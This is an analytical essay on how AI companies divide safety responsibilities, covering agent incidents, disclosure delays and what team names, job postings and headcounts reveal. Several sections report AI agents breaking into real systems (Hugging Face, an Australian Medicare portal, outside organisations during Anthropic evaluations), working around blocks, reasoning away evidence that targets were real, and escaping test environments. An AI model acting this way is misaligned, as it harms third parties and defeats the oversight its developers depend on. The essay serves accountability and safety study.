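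Outsiders have checked only part of this account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the investigators were asked to examine July 7 to 13, while Wijk and colleagues put the start at June 26. Neither period includes the warning in late May, and the investigators focused more on the agents' behavior than on the decisions of OpenAI's managers.

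METR has since asked for deeper investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. To identify an ownership gap, those experts would also need the messages between teams and the rules about who could stop a test.

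### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three outside organizations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest cases dated from April. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had detected the activity.

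The evaluations used an environment run by Irregular, the security company that later tested Astra for OpenAI. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the internet was available and neither company knew. Claude was supposed to break into fictional systems and find a hidden piece of information, so when it came across real systems, it treated them as part of the exercise.

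The models responded differently to evidence that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real in all four of its runs and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model decided that its target was real and stopped, though it had already broken in. Because each model had only one type of incident, this is weak evidence that newer models are better behaved.

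Anthropic first judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks.) By August 31, Anthropic described a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. One was motivated reasoning, as when Mythos 5 reasoned away its doubts. The other was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

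The later description is more convincing, partly because of an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4. In the institute's own test, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet using access the testers had deliberately given it, so closing an accidental connection wouldn't have prevented them. Anthropic also trained a model on 80 real training environments that rewarded cheating or could have done so. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while none of the public models Anthropic tested misbehaved to the same degree. This makes the quality of training environments a plausible part of the explanation for the July incidents, though it doesn't establish what caused them.

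Several groups need to act on these findings. Security staff can block the connection, the evaluation partner can check its setup, and the people who build training exercises can remove rewards for cheating. If Anthropic had kept its first description, that last group might have concluded that it had little to fix.

Even so, the case for an ownership gap is weaker than at OpenAI. Anthropic had described both alignment issues in earlier system cards, so some staff knew about the tendencies. But that knowledge gave little warning of what would happen in a particular test, and nobody had noticed the open connection. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. On the public evidence, the first condition is not met. That conclusion would change if it turned out that someone had seen one of these runs in the spring and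 not known whom to tell.

It is also unclear which company had to verify that the environment was sealed. Anthropic wrote that both could have checked it more carefully, and that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone." That statement doesn't show whether the contract or the evaluation plan assigned the check to anyone.

Anthropic described a clearer example of an ordinary mistake in its training program. Automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so models kept practicing in those environments. The warnings had reached the people responsible for judging them, but those reviewers were under strain because by spring the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April, it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more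 than 10% of them for repair.

After the July incidents, Anthropic added a classifier that can block an attempted escape, end the task and alert a person. It asked outside testers of models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, state what the model may access, confirm that tasks are solvable and monitor runs as they happen. It had already moved product engineers to security work, and it planned an independent review with METR.

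The division of work in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap still leaves it somewhat unclear who should protect strangers from a model under test. The security goals cover protecting the models, so this work fits better under alignment, but alignment researchers don't usually configure a contractor's network. Anthropic does say many of its goals require departments to coordinate across reporting lines.

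### Telling Australia

On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was researching public spending on medicines during an internal test, and when it was blocked, it found a way around the blocks. It accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

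The more serious dispute was about disclosure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On September 10, it emailed the public cybersecurity tip address of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The team wrote that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, and offered a briefing.

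Staff at the agency saw the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity authorities heard about it nine days after it was sent. According to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*, the government services minister, Katy Gallagher, said officials didn't clearly understand what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing later in the month.

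Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it notified the government was unacceptable. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts" and said it was providing technical information to help the affected organizations.

Some checking was reasonable, since OpenAI had a huge number of runs to review and a mistaken confession to a government would have caused its own problems. OpenAI had been much faster in July, when it notified Hugging Face the same day it connected its agents to the attack. But Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and could confirm the connection by comparing stolen credentials. Australia hadn't detected anything, so OpenAI had to reconstruct the event alone. That may explain some of the four weeks between its internal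 record and the email, but not the choice of inbox.

A public inbox, where security researchers normally report flaws in other people's websites, is a strange place for a company to tell a government that its own agent has broken in. The security team may have treated the incident as a vulnerability to report, while staff who deal with governments would have seen that it needed a call to a senior official. The public record doesn't show whether this was an ownership gap, in which the security team couldn't make that call and the government-relations staff didn't know about the incident, or a bad decision by an owner, in which an executive knew in August and chose to wait.

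The Australian government's slow response doesn't excuse OpenAI, but it suggests that governments have a similar difficulty. The staff who read the inbox knew how to validate a flaw in a website, but they and their superiors took time to treat the email as a political and national security matter as well. Australia set up a taskforce to review its procedures and consider whether anyone had committed an offense. OpenAI has announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorization.

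### Which responsibilities can be divided

The agent incidents involved at least four responsibilities, and the public record identifies their owners unevenly.

| Responsibility | Hugging Face | Anthropic's evaluations | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test environment | OpenAI; no team named | Irregular ran it, and both companies could have checked it | OpenAI; no team named |
| Model's conduct | Shared by training and alignment staff | Shared by training and alignment staff | Not stated |
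| Monitoring | Security staff watched the systems; nobody monitored the agents' reasoning | Anthropic and Irregular, with little of it in real time | Not stated for the test; a later review found the intrusion |
| Disclosure | OpenAI, on the day it made the connection | Anthropic, three days after identifying the incidents | OpenAI's security team, about four weeks after recording the incident |

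A single executive responsible for everything a model does could settle disputes between the people who train it and those who test or sell it. But the job would cover rewards, prompts, network security and relations with foreign governments, and no one can follow all of those closely. The executive would need to divide the work again, and the same gaps could open one level down.

It makes more sense to divide prevention among the people with the relevant skills and give each warning one owner until it's resolved. The post-training team can fix a reward and the security team can close a connection, but a researcher who sees an agent using a forbidden message board shouldn't have to decide whether the problem is alignment or security before anyone stops the run. The same rule would help with ordinary products. A tester who thinks a chatbot feels slightly off could tell a named person, who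 must either investigate or explain in writing why the launch should go ahead.

If every suspicious action stops a training run, researchers will lose time to false alarms and may start dismissing alerts, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did. A company can limit this by reserving automatic pauses for severe cases, but it then has to decide what counts as severe before it knows what the next incident will look like.

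OpenAI's new procedure makes it somewhat clearer who is responsible for each warning, but it pages safety, security and research staff together and expects them to pause the activity if they're unsure. Each team might wait for another to act. OpenAI is building a system that would stop an evaluation automatically if nobody responds to the page in time, but it hasn't publicly said who makes the final decision if the teams respond but disagree.

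## What team names, job postings and headcounts can show

Outsiders rarely see an AI company's organization chart, so they infer it from team names, job postings, published papers and news reports about who has left. Some readers think the result shows what the company believes alignment consists of. Sceptics reply that there may be no such theory behind it, because companies rearrange teams for reasons that have little to do with alignment.

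### The sceptical case

OpenAI's record is the sceptics' best evidence. The company ended Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment around the time their leaders left or changed jobs. If it had divided its work according to a theory, it would presumably have looked for new leaders, since the problems were still there. OpenAI seems instead to have set up these teams around particular people.

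Team names also have to attract recruits and impress the public. A grand name like Superalignment was a good way to interest machine-learning researchers from outside the field. A name picked for that purpose can be a poor guide to the team's work. News outlets disagreed about whether Mission Alignment did technical research.

In 2026, OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. *openai swaps chief revenue officer amid executive departures* (Lazarus, 2026) connected that summer's reshuffle with the listing and with competition from Anthropic. Axios covered the safety leaders' departures and the replacement of the revenue chief in the same article. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* lists ten other senior people who left OpenAI during the year. Only three of them worked on safety, ethics or the company's mission, and the rest include the chief operating officer, the chief marketing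 officer and the head of robotics. Departures from so many parts of the company suggest a more general cause than a dispute about alignment.

This account explains when teams change better than it explains how they change. OpenAI may have wanted a simpler organization in the summer of 2026 because of a stock listing, but it could have simplified by putting safety under its lawyers or product managers. It put safety under research instead, and Chen's reason was that safety staff should influence models earlier. Heidecke's departure may also have been a result of the reorganization rather than a cause, since it came afterward according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relays Wired's reporting.

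OpenAI's Preparedness team is a harder case for sceptics because it outlasted both Madry's reassignment and Weng's departure to co-found another AI company. OpenAI then advertised for a new head and hired one. The Preparedness Framework required the company to keep testing its models, so somebody had to do the work whoever was in charge. Perhaps a team depends less on its leader when the company has committed in writing to the work the team does. But one team is weak evidence for a general rule, and people now dispute whether this one still exists.

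### Why an accidental structure still matters

Suppose a company creates a ten-person interpretability team just to keep a famous researcher from joining a competitor, and nobody in management has a view on whether interpretability deserves ten people. A year later, the team has published papers, recruited colleagues with similar interests and asked for more computing power, and its leader attends the meetings where managers set budgets. If nobody famous worked on how several AI systems behave together, no one at those meetings will ask for money to study it.

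The company's staff spend their time as if interpretability mattered more than the behavior of groups of AI systems, though the company never adopted that theory. Newcomers may eventually learn to describe alignment as a list of what the teams do, as Conway's law would suggest.

Sceptics are therefore often right about why a company drew its chart, and OpenAI's team names may be a poor guide to what its leaders believed in 2023. But the chart still matters, because even a structure that came about by accident can help show which problems will get attention next year.

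This reply applies only to structures that direct people and money. Renaming a team changes little if its staff, budget and manager stay the same. A team's work can also change under the same name, as when Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers moved most of their effort away from sparse autoencoders.

### Reading a structure step by step

A careful reader can get some information from public sources without assuming that every change expresses a theory.

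1. Date each source. If a page has no date, find out when it was already online. The entry in which OECD reported the end of Preparedness as fact dates from August 16, and The Next Web added OpenAI's denial to its own article two days later. The entry couldn't have taken the denial into account.
2. For each team, record its name, its problem in the company's own words, the manager it reports to, its number of staff and its powers over training and launches. Leave a blank where there is no evidence. Most teams will have blanks for staff and powers, and a guess based on the team's name is worse than a blank.
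3. Compare the teams' problems with the company's published agenda. If a team's subject appears nowhere in the agenda, the company may have created the team for some other reason.
4. Look for problems on the agenda that no team has taken on. These are possible ownership gaps, although a group with an unrelated name may be doing the work. Monitoring at Google DeepMind in 2024 is an example.
5. Check the result against what the company does, including its papers, the safeguards in its products and its decisions to hold back models.
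6. State what would prove the reading wrong, preferably before looking for more evidence.

Safety frameworks and signed accounts by staff are usually the most reliable sources. In a framework, the company publicly commits to who decides what, and people who work on a team know what it does. But both sources come from interested parties, and a framework can leave out what a reader wants to know.

Job postings are the next most reliable source, because a company wants to describe a job accurately enough to avoid hiring the wrong person. But recruiters reuse old text, and a posting shows only that the company hoped to hire someone. Press reports are less reliable on titles and responsibilities, because reporters often work from a leaked memo or another outlet's story. They are still the main source for departures and disputes that a company would prefer not to announce. Lists compiled by outsiders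 are the least reliable evidence of structure, since they depend on all the other sources, but they are a good way to find those sources.

This ranking doesn't hold in every case. For example, a leaked memo from last week is probably better evidence of who reports to whom than a staff account from two years ago.

### Anthropic's robustness researchers

Anthropic's job advertisement for its Robustness Team described the team as part of both Alignment Science and the company's "broader safeguards organization." The team worked on resistance to jailbreaks, automated red-teaming, monitoring and threat modeling.

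Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team worked on several of the same subjects. It still had that name when Sharma resigned in February 2026, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic, Warning ‘The World Is in Peril’* (2026). The team's name and subjects are not enough to conclude that Anthropic had stopped treating jailbreaks as an alignment problem and had moved them to the people who prevent misuse. Such a move would be a change in its theory of alignment.

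The dates don't establish this. The Robustness posting is undated, and a job board had a copy by August 2025. Anthropic created the Safeguards Research Team that same year, so the posting could be older or newer than the team. The wording doesn't settle the order either. Anthropic gave models that would need its AI Safety Level 3 protections as an example of "powerful future systems," which seems to place the text before May 2025, when it released its first model under those protections. But the same phrase appears in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* posting, which also refers to the Claude 4 system card, so Anthropic evidently hadn't updated the sentence when Claude 4 came out.

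Another Anthropic job posting, online by January 2026, listed seven current topics for Alignment Science, including Safeguards Research, which covered work such as defenses against adversarial attacks. The company was apparently still treating this work as part of alignment research. The work seems to have belonged to both alignment and safeguards, which fits the Safeguards Research Team's original plan to develop monitoring for both misuse and misalignment.

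| | Robustness role | Alignment Science role | Safeguards red-team role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Undated, online by August 2025 | Undated, online by January 2026 | July 10, 2026, updated August 21 |
| Place in the company | Alignment Science and the safeguards organization | Alignment Science | Safeguards (Trust & Safety) |
| Problem | Jailbreaks, automated red-teaming, monitoring and threat modeling | Seven topics, including Safeguards Research | Abuse of Anthropic's products |
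| Power over launches | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The last role shows that jobs with "red team" in their names can involve different work. Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) describes a job finding ways to abuse the company's products, including account manipulation and payment fraud. The company asked for experience in areas such as penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission. This work has more in common with preventing fraud at a bank than with the Frontier Red Team's research on the newest models. Counting every "red team" advertisement as evidence of interest in dangerous capabilities would wrongly include this one.

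Job postings may also reuse text that doesn't describe the team that is hiring. The Robustness and Alignment Science postings list the same six sample projects, including experiments on AI debate. Anthropic probably copied the list from one posting to the other or took both from a template, so the list is weak evidence that the Robustness Team worked on debate. The Robustness application form also asked candidates which of seven teams or projects interested them most. The options included pre-training, interpretability and product, but not robustness or safeguards.

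None of the three postings states how many people the team had or whether it could delay a launch. Anthropic mentioned experiments that would feed into its Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework, but a team can contribute evidence without having a say in the decision. To learn whether it has one, a reader has to check the policy itself.

A dated account by staff could still prove the better reading wrong if it showed that the Robustness and Safeguards Research teams had existed at the same time, with different managers and projects. The similarity between them would then be mostly in the wording.

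### Counting DeepMind's safety staff

When asked in 2024 how many people worked on Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, Rohin Shah replied that any figure from 30 to 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. The count left out people who worked on the safety of present-day models or on adversarial robustness, and there was no sharp line between the team's projects and Gemini Safety's.

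Shah led the team, but his estimate of its size still ranged from 30 to 50 people. The team's reported growth is more informative. It had nearly doubled in under two years, so it would have grown from about 16 people at the start of 2023 to 30 in 2024, or from about 26 to 50. Shah called his way of drawing the team's boundaries arbitrary, but he expected other ways to give similar growth rates. Outsiders could therefore be fairly confident about the growth rate, even though they couldn't say whether the team had gained 14 people or 24.

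Adding the responsibility team, which had about 90 people when Google decided to move it in August 2026, gives a very different picture.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety team, 2024 | 30 | 50 |
| Responsibility team, 2026 | 90 | 90 |
| Simple sum | 120 | 140 |
| Technical team's share of the sum | 25% | 36% |

With the responsibility staff included, DeepMind appears to have roughly three to four times as many safety staff. It also appears to employ about two or three people on responsibility for every one on technical safety. Neither conclusion follows, because the figures are two years apart. If the technical team had kept growing by 37% a year, the figure it reported for part of 2024, it would have reached 56 to 94 people by 2026, and it could have been larger than the responsibility team. (That growth rate is only an assumption, since the team may have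 grown faster or stopped growing.)

The sum is also hard to interpret because of what the teams work on. The responsibility team's weapons-related testing overlaps with the technical team's plan, but its research on chatbots' psychological effects doesn't, so the sum includes some people who don't work on severe risk. It also leaves out Gemini Safety, which works on current models, so it isn't a full count of people working on safety.

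When the reorganization moved the responsibility staff to Google's global affairs organization, a count of DeepMind's safety staff would have fallen by 90, even if all 90 people kept working on safety. A count of Google's safety staff would have stayed the same.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. OpenAI's figure of about 200 safety staff is four to seven times the size of DeepMind's technical team in 2024. But OpenAI's structure included people who wrote policy for its models or ran investigations, whereas Shah counted one team. Headcounts are most useful when one company counts the people doing the same kind of work at two different times.

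### Counting papers

Published research is a more direct sign of what people work on, but it has its own gaps. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, part of an outside survey of AI safety research, lists the company's safety teams, its public agenda and 14 recent outputs. The outputs are grouped below, mostly by title.

| Subject | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 |
| Training or steering a model to behave better | 3 |
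| Monitoring a model's reasoning | 2 |
| Evaluating dangerous capabilities | 2 |
| The overall safety plan | 2 |

A large number of papers on a method may mean that a company is confident in it, or that its researchers are rethinking it in public. The evidence here suggests that interpretability was DeepMind's main safety bet, but one of the five interpretability outputs reports the negative results that led the researchers to give sparse autoencoders lower priority, and two others argue for a different direction.

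Shallow Review puts amplified oversight first in its list of teams, but only one of the 14 outputs clearly comes from that team. It is MONA, a training method meant to prevent multi-step cheating. None of the 14 is about debate, so someone relying on the count might conclude that DeepMind had lost interest in debate, when most of the subteam was running debate experiments that it hadn't yet published.

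DeepMind's technical staff said in 2024 that other teams did a lot of practical safety work, such as automated red-teaming of Gemini, but usually didn't publish it because most of the effort went into applying known techniques. A count of papers therefore favors research teams over teams that protect products, whatever the company's priorities.

Author lists can show work across subteams that an org chart would miss. David Elson worked on both monitoring papers, a method for making models more resistant to flattery and jailbreaks, and a project to steer Gemini's behavior. Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on interpretability and monitoring. If researchers regularly work across subteams, the boundaries between those subteams are weaker evidence of how the company divides the problem.

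The Shallow Review page has no date, and its team list differs from the one Shah and Farquhar gave in July 2026. The page puts AI control and alignment evaluations under the heading Loss of Control and doesn't include Deep Alignment. The simplest explanation is that the page's list is older, but the reviewers may have grouped the same people differently. The staff account is the better source for the team's structure in 2026.

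### The wrong head of Safety Systems

Press reports can get even simple facts about a company's team structure wrong. After David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, Mint reported that he led the company's Safety Systems team and had been promoted to that job in 2024. He had actually led safety transparency, one function within Safety Systems.

Robinson described his own job in his Atlantic essay, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*: "I led the writing of the safety reports we published with each major launch." Tom's Hardware gave his title as Safety Transparency Lead. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, placed his job in a Trustworthy AI team inside Safety Systems, though its headline called him the "head" of safety. The Indian Express called him a safety employee.

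The dates show that Robinson could not have been head of Safety Systems. Heidecke took the job in 2024, after Weng left, and kept it until July 2026, when Jain became interim head. The Mint profile also contradicts itself, because it lists Heidecke among earlier departures as head of Safety Systems.

The mistake would make it look as if OpenAI had lost two heads of Safety Systems in about three months, and as if Robinson had been responsible for the safeguards he criticized. His job was to explain those safeguards to the public. He saw the evidence behind many launches in that job, so his opinion deserves attention, but it isn't an admission of fault.

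Jain was interim head of safety systems in July, "head of safety" in OpenAI's August statement and head of safety systems in news reports at the end of September. OpenAI may have made her appointment permanent, or people may have dropped the word "interim."

### Decisions as a check

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra reveals more about Safety Systems than its name does. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what work it had done. She also described a trade-off, since a model that is careful about its limits may give up too easily on difficult tasks. She said GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to this than earlier models.

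In 2023, OpenAI described Safety Systems as a team for reducing misuse of its current products. Three years later, the team's head explained a decision that weighed a model's usefulness against the risk that it might exceed its instructions, even when the user had no bad intention. The team had kept its name, but its job had apparently grown to include part of what OpenAI once assigned to Superalignment, as well as some ordinary questions of product quality.

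Jain's statement doesn't show that she made the decision. OpenAI's November account of how it manages risk describes who may review or oversee such decisions, but not who makes them. A documented case in which Jain wanted to hold back a model and Chen or Altman wanted to release it would show more about her team's power than any title or job posting.
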